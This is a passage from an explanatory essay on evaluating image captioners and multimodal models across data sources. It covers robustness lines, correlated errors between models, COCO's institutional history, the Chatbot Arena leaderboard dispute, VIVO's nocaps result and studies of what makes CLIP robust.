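The modified captioner's detector was trained on Open Images, the collection that nocaps comes from, so the captioner is not simply more robust. In Miller and colleagues' simplified setting, this training counts as information about the direction of the shift. On images from a third source, with objects that neither COCO nor Open Images covers, the same decoder might force wrong names into the captions.

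Although the modified version scored lower than the plain one on COCO, it scored higher, 79.3 against 78.1, on the nocaps images that contain only objects common in COCO captions. One possible reason is that only the nocaps writers had a list of object names, so a word forced into the caption, such as "tree", would match COCO captions less often.

### What a line for captioners would need

Five captioners with different sources of help cannot define a baseline. To measure the effective robustness of a captioner, a tester would need:

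- **A few dozen baseline captioners** that have learned from the same home corpus and nothing else, with home scores from poor to very good. The line is unreliable beyond the range of scores that went into it.
- **A score with fixed limits and the same meaning on both sources.** The share of captions that graders accept is suitable. CIDEr, whose scale changes with the test set, is not.
- **A check on captioners left out of the fit.** If the line predicts their outside scores badly, distance from it means nothing.

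Human graders, or a judge model checked against human grades, would have to grade 24,000 captions to compare 30 baselines on 400 images from each of two sources.

Human ratings that Tran and colleagues collected in 2016 allow a rough comparison of two Microsoft captioners. Graders rated 67.4 percent of the older system's captions as excellent or good on COCO and 25.4 percent on Instagram, so the odds were about six times lower on Instagram. Its successor reached 73.4 percent on COCO. If its odds fell by the same factor, it would reach 31.2 percent on Instagram, and the actual figure was 31.5 percent. For images from the MIT collection, the same calculation predicts 43.2 percent, and the actual figure was 44.9 percent. These results show little sign that the successor handled the change of source any better than the older system. The calculation assumes that the line relating the log-odds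 on the two sources has a slope of 1, because the slope can't be estimated from a single baseline.

### Estimates without labelled outside data

The line can also be estimated without correct answers for the outside images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the share of images on which two classifiers give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Where accuracy outside follows a line, agreement outside tends to follow nearly the same one, so a tester can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy outside.

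Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one pair of classifiers agrees on 80 percent of home images and 50 percent of outside images, and another pair agrees on 90 and 69 percent. For both pairs, the odds of agreement are about a quarter as high on outside images. Applying the same ratio to accuracy, a classifier that gets 85 percent of home images right should get about 59 percent of outside images right.

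Estimating accuracy from agreement fails when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If every captioner trained on COCO calls a shotgun a baseball bat, they agree but are all wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict accuracy without labels, found that these methods fail when the outside images reverse a strong misleading cue. In tests on one kind of object at a time, without such a cue, agreement usually ranked the outside scores well, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.92. It is also hard to decide when two captions agree. A tester could compare the objects they mention, or have a judge model decide whether they describe the same scene.

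Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, take the misleading cues as their starting point. They worked with multimodal models that answer yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Their method predicts a model's error on a new source from its error at home, how much it relies on each cue, and how often that cue misleads on the new source:

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{home error} + \sum_j R_j\, d_j$$

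To measure how much a model relies on the surrounding scene as a cue, $R_j$, an object is erased from a photograph, the things that usually accompany it are left in place, and the model is asked whether the object is there. $R_j$ is the error rate on these questions minus the error rate on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The subtraction allows for models that tend to answer yes whatever the question. The shift $d_j$ is the share of questions on the new source for which the cue suggests the wrong answer, as estimated by a separate detector.

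Suppose model A has a home error of 10 percent and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has a home error of 16 percent and a reliance of 10 points. If the scene misleads on 10 percent of the new questions, the predicted errors are 14 percent for A and 17 percent for B. If it misleads on 80 percent, they are 42 percent and 24 percent. A has the lower predicted error only when the scene misleads on less than 20 percent of the questions, so the better choice depends on the source.

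Mohammad and Younis preregistered tests of the method on new images from Objects365 and OpenImages, where the scene suggested the wrong answer to 80 percent of questions. The models it chose had an average error of 18.8 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for models chosen by home error. Mohammad and Younis had predicted that the method would also help on COCO, but it did not.

They also tested a simpler approach, choosing the most confident model, which is related to the confidence method Guillory and colleagues used for classifiers. When text pasted on the picture said a visible object wasn't there, the most confident model scored more than 40 percentage points below the best one. The new method stayed within 3 points of the best.

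The method does not run any candidate model on the new images, but it needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new source to measure how often the detector is wrong. A tester comparing only a few models could use that many labels to grade them directly. The method saves more when there are many candidates or many sources. It covers only cues that someone has named beforehand, and it applies to yes/no questions rather than captions. The way it measures reliance on a cue would extend easily to captions, though. A tester could erase the boats from pictures of water and count how often each captioner still mentions a boat.

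### Scores for the worst group

None of these summaries shows whether a captioner fails badly on one kind of picture. For this, researchers divide the test images into groups and report the lowest score as well as the average. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the right answer and a cue that should not matter, such as a boat on land or water without a boat. If $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, then

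$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

A classifier can do badly on a small group of images with almost no effect on its average accuracy. If 5 percent of images are atypical, and the classifier gets 97 percent of the typical images right but only 57 percent of the atypical ones, its average accuracy is 95 percent.

The ranking of captioners on nocaps depends on how the scores are summarized. Plain Up-Down has a slightly higher CIDEr score than Neural Baby Talk over all the validation images, 55.3 to 53.9. But on the images that contain only unfamiliar objects, Up-Down scores 31.3 and Neural Baby Talk 54.0, which are 33 and 56 percent of the human score on those images. On SPICE, Neural Baby Talk leads on the same images by only 8.6 to 8.3.

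The lowest of several group scores is too low on average, because a group can score lowest partly by chance. Suppose a captioner produces acceptable captions for 80 percent of images in each of ten groups. With 50 test images per group, each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 71 percent. With 200 images per group, it will average about 76 percent. A tester should therefore use groups of the same size for the benchmark and for the outside images, or find the worst group with half of the images and measure its score on the other half.

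Sorting images into groups requires someone to label the cue in each one, but atypical images can be found without these labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, perturbs the training images of a trained classifier and records where its answers change. The answers tend to stay the same for images that fit a shortcut, and change more easily for the others, which the classifier had to learn one by one. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually suit them, rebalancing the training data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when correct group labels were used.

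Such repairs can lower the score on ordinary images, much as the forced names did for Up-Down on COCO. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports this for two multimodal models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL. As the share of images with misleading cues in their extra training data grew, both models did better on images with such cues, including kinds they had not trained on, and worse on images without them.

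The mix of images determines whether the average rises or falls. If a repair raises the score by 24 points on atypical images and lowers it by 2 points on the rest, the average rises only when more than about 8 percent of the images are atypical. Readers can repeat this calculation for their own mix if the tester reports the score and the number of images for each group.

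## What a benchmark shared by many companies can and cannot show

From 2015, competing companies and universities trained and tested their captioners on the same dataset, COCO, and scored the captions with the same program. This made it easy to see whose captioner was best on COCO, but a flaw in COCO could affect all the captioners.

### How COCO became common property

Ten researchers from Microsoft Research, Facebook AI Research and five academic institutions created COCO. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that Microsoft paid the crowd workers, who spent more than 70,000 hours on the dataset, or about 35 years of full-time work.

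COCO began as a dataset for finding and outlining objects, and captions were added later. To choose the objects, Lin and colleagues combined an older list with common words for visible things and asked children aged 4 to 8 to name what they saw. The researchers then scored the 272 candidates for how common, useful and varied they were, and kept 91. For the 2014 release, they outlined objects from only 80 of these categories. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, and mirrors, windows and street signs because they were hard to label. Researchers interested in object detection therefore helped decide which photographs captioning models would learn from.

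COCO was a reasonable choice for detection. Lin and colleagues trained one object detector on COCO and another on PASCAL, an older collection, and tested both on each. The PASCAL detector's average precision was 29.6 on PASCAL and 16.9 on COCO, while the COCO detector's was 26.8 on PASCAL and 19.1 on COCO. By the formula used earlier for COCO and Flickr30k captions, the home advantage is only 2.5 points, so most of the PASCAL detector's drop on COCO arises because COCO is harder. But the test covered only PASCAL's 20 kinds of object, all of which Lin and colleagues had deliberately included in COCO.

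Chen and colleagues added the captions and built the evaluation server. Developers had been using different programs to compute the same metrics, so their published scores were hard to compare. The server scored everyone's captions the same way. Its operators kept the test captions private and limited the number of submissions to discourage overfitting.

Vinyals and colleagues report that each group could submit at most five times in the 2015 challenge. Human judges then assessed the 15 most promising entries. The top five came from Google, two teams at Microsoft, a Montreal and Toronto team, and Berkeley. The organisers recommended training on COCO but did not require it.

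A hidden test is only as trustworthy as the people who keep it, and some of the people behind this server were also competitors. Four of the seven people who wrote the server paper (Fang, Gupta, Dollár and Zitnick) also co-wrote the paper on the Microsoft captioner that tied for first place in the judging. Two of the seven, Vedantam and Zitnick, had helped invent CIDEr, the score used to rank the teams. There is no sign that these overlaps affected the result, and Google's team, which had nobody on the server paper, had the highest CIDEr score.

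Chen and colleagues hoped to repeat the human judging every year. COCO's website lists detection challenges up to 2020 but a captioning challenge only for 2015. The site still has a caption leaderboard, so later developers could compete on automatic scores, apparently without the human judging that had contradicted those scores in 2015.

COCO also shaped the captions from a Microsoft service that Tran and colleagues put online for anyone to use. One part of the service wrote candidate captions and another ranked them by how well they fitted the image. Both were trained on COCO, so someone who uploaded a holiday photograph would usually get a sentence in the style of COCO's crowd workers.

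The Microsoft team worked around some of COCO's limits. COCO's rules kept names out of captions, so the team trained separate networks to recognise celebrities and about 5,000 landmarks. It also used about 2,500 graded examples, roughly 70 percent of them from outside COCO, to train a small model to spot doubtful captions. When confidence was low, the service gave a vaguer description, such as "this image is about" followed by an object.

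This fallback raised the share of excellent or good captions on Instagram from 31.5 to 47.9 percent, much more than the rest of the redesign had. Part of the gain came from giving less information in the captions, but the result shows how much a product can improve on unfamiliar images when its developers collect a few judgments of its captions for those images.

### The case for a shared test

Government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when interest and funding had collapsed. They wanted a better idea of what their grants were buying, according to Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. In this arrangement, often called the common task method, everyone works on the same problem with the same data and measure, and anyone can see the results.

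Because COCO was free to download, a small university group could use it to compete with Google, although it still had to pay for computing. A shared benchmark also lets outsiders follow progress. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch said that perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a given paper in detail, while a benchmark score makes its contribution clear to many more people. He and his colleagues also say benchmarks sped up the field, because researchers no longer had to wait for peer review or agreement on theory.

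Vinyals and colleagues write that the leaderboard motivated them to keep improving their captioner until the deadline. They also released a version of their program, so other groups could check and build on the results.

A simple model shows which conclusions a shared test supports. Let $x_i$ be captioner $i$'s score on the test and $q_i$ the score it would get on the images a user cares about. The test flatters every entrant by the same amount $b$, and $e_i$ covers luck and anything that suits only that entrant:

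$$x_i = q_i + b + e_i$$

In a comparison of two captioners, the shared part cancels:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Averaging over many captioners tends to cancel the individual parts $e_i$, but the shared part $b$ remains. If COCO inflates the scores of COCO-trained captioners by 20 points, the average score of sixteen such captioners will still be about 20 points too high. Sixteen high COCO scores are therefore not sixteen separate pieces of evidence that captioners work on other photographs.

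Classifiers scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set but mostly kept their order. A shared benchmark is usually better evidence of which system is ahead than of how well any of them will do on other images. Even the order can change if a benchmark favors some systems over others, and the two versions of Up-Down ranked differently on COCO and nocaps for this reason.

### A few corpora, built by a few institutions

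To find out how concentrated research is, Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. They divided 26,691 papers among 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition, and computed a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this measure for inequality of income. If $n$ datasets have $x_1, \dots, x_n$ uses, with an average of $\bar x$, it is

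$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2 \bar x}$$

Koch and colleagues multiplied this coefficient by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if 60 papers used the first, 15 each used the second and third, and 5 each the last two. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

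Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Each dataset was counted only under its last author's institution, so COCO would count toward one of the seven institutions that built it. Because some of the datasets were joint work, their use is concentrated, but less than this count indicates.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5 percent of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. It also relies on Papers With Code, so it is not independent confirmation.

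Computer vision researchers also often use datasets made for other tasks. In at least half of the vision tasks, such datasets made up 71.9 percent or more of dataset use. The equivalent figure for language tasks was under 27.4 percent. COCO Captions is a mild case because Chen and colleagues collected new captions for it, but the photographs came from searches designed for object detection. Nobody chose them because they needed describing for a blind person or a search engine.

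Such concerns date back to at least 1992, when the editor of a leading journal complained that researchers measured accuracy on standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task" (quoted in *Machine Learning that Matters*, 2012). According to *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), a dataset can gain so much authority that researchers equate a better score on it with progress.

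Koch and colleagues suggest a social reason why this persists. Researchers create new datasets for their tasks, but reviewers are less impressed by results on a little-known dataset, even if it suits the problem better. The institutions that build the famous datasets therefore influence which problems other researchers work on.

None of this proves that concentration has done harm, as Koch stressed in the interview. He and his colleagues measured how exposed the field is to the risk, and they give good reasons for some concentration. A new benchmark needs many users before anyone knows whether it works, and few institutions can afford to build a large one. In captioning, a shared measure has done harm in at least one documented case. Rohrbach and colleagues found that further training to raise TopDown's CIDEr score on COCO made its captions more likely to mention objects that were not in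 the image.

### When every system fails on the same images

Suppose three companies' captioners each fail on 30 percent of images. A user might run all three, expecting that at least one will usually get the image right. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on only

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7 percent of images. If they fail on exactly the same images, the figure is 30 percent, and the second and third captioners add nothing.

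Captioners can fail together without copying one another. Say that 20 percent of images contain something rare in everyone's training data, and that each captioner fails on 90 percent of these and 15 percent of the rest. Each then fails on 30 percent overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, all three fail on

$$0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.8 \times 0.15^3 \approx 0.149$$

or about 15 percent of images, more than five times the figure for full independence. In all three cases, the benchmark would give each captioner the same score of 70 percent. To distinguish the cases, a tester needs to know which images each captioner failed on.

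If the benchmark has no pictures of the rare things, even a comparison of failures image by image will not show the overlap.

### Correlated errors in current models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer to text questions, using two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

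Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, and more accurate models had more errors in common. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

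Random guessing is a weak baseline for this agreement because both people and models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will make the same "error", and such questions account for a larger share of a better model's errors. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, though this hardly explains why two models would agree almost every time.

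*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If $n$ forecasts have errors of similar size with an average correlation of $r$, their average is as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

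independent forecasts. For three models and $r = 0.77$, this is about 1.2, so adding two more companies' models is worth about a fifth of an independent one.

The paper contrasts 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human values come from earlier research on different questions. Forecasts also have a source of shared error that captions lack. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount. A photograph usually either contains a dolphin or doesn't, so the figure for captioners could be lower.

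Neither study used images, but multimodal models also share weaknesses. Annotators in CapArena, for example, noticed that models had trouble with clocks and unusual scenes. A tester can measure how much captioners' failures overlap by having people grade several captioners on the same images. If three captioners each fail on 30 percent of 400 images, and their failures are independent, all three should fail on about 11 of the same images. If all three actually fail on 50, the user should look at those 50 before paying for a second captioner.

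Correlated errors also affect judge models. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company mark the others' answers. These judges overestimated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Similarly, a judge that mistakes a shotgun for a baseball bat may approve a caption that makes the same mistake. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace having people check some of the verdicts.

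### Hidden tests, submission limits and separate tracks

Hiding the reference captions stops developers from training on them, and a limit on submissions restricts how much they can learn by trial and error. Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best score of five will be about $1.2\sigma$ too high on average, and the best of 50 about $2.2\sigma$. A limit of five therefore roughly halves this error compared with 50 tries. COCO's limit applied to each group, so Microsoft's two teams had ten tries between them.

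These measures protect the test from its users, but a hidden test can still share the biases of the training data.

The organisers can also replace the test images from time to time. Developers then have less time to adapt to any one set, but new scores are not comparable with old ones, because even a carefully chosen replacement can be harder. Running some older captioners on each new set solves this, if they are still available. If the test lacks certain kinds of image, every company's score has the same gap, and replacing the images fixes it only if the new ones come from a different source.

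nocaps limits what developers may train on. Agrawal and colleagues allow entrants to its main leaderboard to use image captions from COCO but from nowhere else, although they may add plain text and object labels. Systems trained on other captions go to a separate leaderboard, "nocaps (XD)". Entrants must also say so if they use the true object labels for the test images, which are public.

On the main leaderboard, all developers have the same captions to train on, so a higher score is evidence of a better method or better use of other data. On the other leaderboard, a higher score may come simply from more captions, which is fine for a user who cares only about the result. The division works only if developers know and disclose what they trained on. Current multimodal models learn from very large numbers of captions from the web, so they do not qualify for the main leaderboard, and on the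 other it may be impossible to tell why one model scores higher than another.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Instead of using a fixed test, Chatbot Arena has let visitors type in any request they like since 2023. They receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one in CapArena turns the votes into ratings. Most of the votes concern text, though the site also tests models that accept images. New requests arrive every day, so nobody can memorise the test.

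Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could still gain an unfair advantage. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month or so before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of the test data, respectively, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models together. The site had quietly withdrawn 205 models from comparison but officially listed only 47 as retired.

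Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models. They disclose this in the paper. Arena, which runs the site, has its own interest in the matter and published a reply that disputes several of the claims:

| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private testing | only some companies knew that they could test many versions | open to all under a policy public since March 2024, and Cohere tested nine versions in 2025 |
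| Gain from publishing the best version | large, and over 100 points in a simulation as Arena reads it | about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero with new votes |
| Share of open models | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| Value of training on Arena data | up to 112% better | measured on a separate test of 500 questions, with a model as judge |

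The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, which developers can download without getting everything used to build them. Their two figures add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's 40.9 percent.

The likely gain from picking the best version shrinks as the number of votes grows, as Arena says. In one case, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1054, each uncertain by about 20 to 27 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is 10 to 14 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 20 to 28 points too high. A model with a 28-point lead is expected to win 54 percent of the time. Twenty-eight points is enough to change the order of closely matched models, but it is far less than 100 points.

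Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for a version designed to please voters. BetaKit, a technology news site, reports that Meta had put a version of Llama 4 on Arena that was tuned to human preferences and differed from the one it released. Arena changed its policy in response. A user who chose Llama 4 because of that rating would have got a different model from the one people had voted on.

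The training experiment resembles the results for COCO and Flickr30k. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. As Arena points out, this test is not the live site, so the size of the gain there is unknown. But training on requests from Arena's visitors very likely helps a model please them. These visitors have habits of their own, as Flickr's photographers do, and companies with more of their requests can learn those habits better.

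Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena promised less, saying that it would mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The label would deal with lucky scores, but outsiders still would not know how many versions had failed.

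### Private tests

A user can avoid most of these problems with a private set of images that no developer has seen. The set can match the user's needs, and nobody can tune a captioner to it in advance, but other people cannot check the result. If a company reports that its captioner did best on its own private images, readers cannot tell whether the images were typical or how many other tests the company left out.

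An independent organisation can reduce this problem by keeping the images private and publishing the results for every system tested, how it chose the images, and who graded the captions. But the images become harder to keep private as they are used. To test a captioner that runs on a company's computers, the tester has to send the images there, and after that their privacy depends only on the company's rules on keeping and reusing customers' data.

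## Testing models trained on very broad or undisclosed data

Anyone can look through COCO to see what it lacks, so it is easy to find unfamiliar images for testing a captioner trained only on COCO. Current multimodal models have learned from millions or billions of web images, and companies rarely publish a list of them. If such a model describes sketches well, it may be good at handling unfamiliar images, or it may have seen many sketches. The model is useful for captioning sketches either way, but only the first explanation gives a reason to trust it on images that are rare on the web.

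### Web captions against detailed annotations

In *Understanding Guided Image Captioning Performance across Domains*, Ng, Pang and colleagues (2020) compared two training corpora with similar numbers of captions. Conceptual Captions has 3.3 million web images with one caption each. Visual Genome has about 107,000 images, but people wrote an average of 34 short captions for different parts of each.

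Their captioners took a guiding word along with the image, so a user could ask about the cake in a picture of a birthday party. The test used 1,000 images from Open Images, which neither captioner had trained on. Raters graded the captions for information, correctness and fluency, and the table gives the average on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the guiding words | Trained on Conceptual Captions | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on both |
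|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image labelling service | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| An object detector trained on Visual Genome | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The Conceptual Captions captioner did better only with Google's labels, which include "love" and "adventure" as well as objects. Both rows use the same photographs, so unfamiliar photographs can't explain why the Visual Genome captioner did so much worse in the first row. It had trouble with the guiding words, and with Google's labels, 29 percent of its captions neither repeated nor paraphrased the guiding word, compared with 4 percent for the other captioner.

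The size of the vocabulary doesn't explain this, because Visual Genome has more different guiding words (75,400 against 43,200). Ng and colleagues suggest that the reason is how evenly the training data use them. They measure this by entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of guiding word $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 10.6 bits for Conceptual Captions and 9.7 bits for Visual Genome. A corpus that used $2^H$ distinct words equally often would have an entropy of $H$ bits, so these values correspond to about 1,550 words for Conceptual Captions and 830 for Visual Genome. By this measure the web captions are nearly twice as varied. The explanation is plausible, but the corpora also differ in their number of photographs and in who wrote the captions, and the experiment didn't separate these factors.

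### VIVO and the human score on nocaps

*VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft captioner that exceeded the human CIDEr score in 2020 under the main nocaps leaderboard's rules, which allow extra object labels but no captions from outside COCO. The captioner learned object names from tagged pictures and learned to write sentences from COCO.

The first stage used 1.7 million Open Images pictures with tags from about 6,400 classes, such as "person" and "accordion". The model received vectors for regions of a picture and the picture's tags, with some of the tags hidden, and had to predict the hidden ones. This required it to connect the look of an accordion with the word.

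Tags have no natural order, which causes a problem when two are hidden. If the hidden tags are "dog" and "cat", the model should get full credit for predicting them the other way round. VIVO therefore pairs the predictions with the hidden tags in whichever way fits best. If $p_i(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to tag $t$ in blank $i$, and $\alpha$ is a way of pairing blanks with tags, the best pairing is

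$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_\alpha \sum_i \left(1 - p_i(t_{\alpha(i)})\right)$$

Training then raises the probabilities of the tags under that pairing. In a trial that used a tenth of the pictures, the captioner scored 69.6 CIDEr on nocaps without this first stage, 75.8 with the tags in a fixed order, and 77.8 with the best pairing.

In the second stage, the model trained on COCO's images, tags and captions, and learned to build sentences around the tags. For a new picture, an object detector supplies the tags and the model writes the caption one word at a time. For one nocaps picture, a version trained without the first stage produced "a large piece of art is displayed on the beach", while VIVO produced "a turtle that is laying down on the beach".

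The table gives scores on the nocaps test images.

| | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIVO, CIDEr | 89.0 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 86.6 |
| People, CIDEr | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| VIVO, SPICE | 12.9 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| People, SPICE | 15.0 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 14.6 |

Microsoft's blog post *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks* announced the result. The claim is true of the overall CIDEr score, where VIVO leads by 1.3 points. On images with only unfamiliar objects, which were the reason for building nocaps, people lead by 11.5 points. These images make up 18 percent of the test set. If they made up more than about 26 percent, and the other two groups kept the same proportions to each other, people would lead overall.

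Human captions score higher on SPICE in all three groups. CIDEr also gives higher scores to typical sentences than to individual ones, as the 2015 COCO challenge showed. The Microsoft team had tuned its model for the benchmark, and the last step of training was reinforcement learning, which in captioning usually rewards a high CIDEr score. On the validation images, this step raised CIDEr from 85.3 to 88.3, past the human score of 87.1, while SPICE rose only from 12.2 to 12.4. Nobody asked judges to compare VIVO's captions with human ones, which would be needed to support a claim about human performance.

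VIVO showed that a captioner can learn a word without seeing it in a caption. But its tagged pictures came from Open Images, as the nocaps pictures do, so the "novel" objects were new only to its caption training. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a captioner handles objects absent from all of its training data. Even with the tags, VIVO's vocabulary was not fully reliable. *NOC-REK* (2022) shows examples in which a later captioner that also used VIVO's training left out the novel object.

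### What makes CLIP robust

The best evidence on broad training data comes from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other texts. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller loss: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective.

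To test the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, the way CLIP was trained, and another on the same pictures with class labels. The model trained with text showed roughly the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other images as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so text alone had not made it more robust.

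They also trained a model without text on 15 million Flickr pictures from YFCC, then taught it classes by searching the captions for class names. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures, without using a language model. Earlier experiments had shown that adding more pictures from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness. Large gains in robustness came only from changing the source of the pictures. Text helps indirectly, since it lets developers use varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them.

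But "variety" can mean two things. CLIP may have learned more general features from many kinds of pictures, or its training data may simply have included pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing the most similar pictures and training CLIP again. They began with 200 million pictures from LAION, a public web corpus, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test picture $t$, they removed every LAION picture $x$ that was closer to it than any ImageNet picture $z$:

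$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for two pictures. After the removal, the training data were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is. The table gives accuracy on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's objects and on renditions such as paintings and patterns.

| LAION pictures removed | Number removed | Sketches | Renditions |
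|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those closest to the sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those closest to the renditions | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the training pictures closest to the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.8 percent. A classifier trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14 percent of the sketches right. Close matches in the training data therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

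This procedure removes a sketch of a dog if the test has a similar one, but leaves sketches of other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. After the earlier study's broadest removal, at least 6.4 percent of the remaining pictures, or about 12 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set.

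Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that their classifier had marked as natural with high confidence. This version did significantly worse on renditions, and they conclude that much of CLIP's success with renditions came from training on them. They call CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles an illusion.

Both results can be true, because CLIP doesn't need to have seen a sketch of a dog to recognise one, but it benefits greatly from having seen sketches of other things. Broad data therefore remove much of the drop for styles they include, but much less for styles they leave out. These experiments all tested CLIP on choosing a class name, which is easier than writing a caption. They still matter for captioning because some multimodal models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP's encoder to process images.

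### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

The CLIP experiments were possible because LAION is public. When a company doesn't disclose a model's training data, nobody outside the company can count or remove the sketches in it.

Suppose images fall into kinds, such as sketches, street scenes and screenshots. Let $w_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in the source of the training data, $v_k$ its share among the images that a user cares about, and $e_k$ the model's failure rate on that kind. If the failure rate for each kind is the same in both places, the failure rate rises from the training source to the user's images by

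$$\sum_k v_k e_k - \sum_k w_k e_k = \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\, e_k$$

A tester can count $v_k$ and measure $e_k$, but doesn't know $w_k$. The tester can therefore measure the failure rate on the user's images, $\sum_k v_k e_k$, but not the drop. Calling a kind of image out-of-distribution is a guess that its $w_k$ is close to zero.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *OODBench* that models trained on the web have no fixed list of categories, so a tester can't pick a category outside it. The model may have seen even very rare objects, and a test built from them may have little to do with practical use.

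Testers are as uncertain about the training captions as they are about the images. Developers have found that models learn more from detailed captions than from alt text, and they often have another model write the detailed captions. Even if a company disclosed where its images came from, a tester might not know how the training captions described them, and so could not tell whether a low CIDEr score came only from a difference in style between the model's captions and the benchmark's.

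### Workable substitutes

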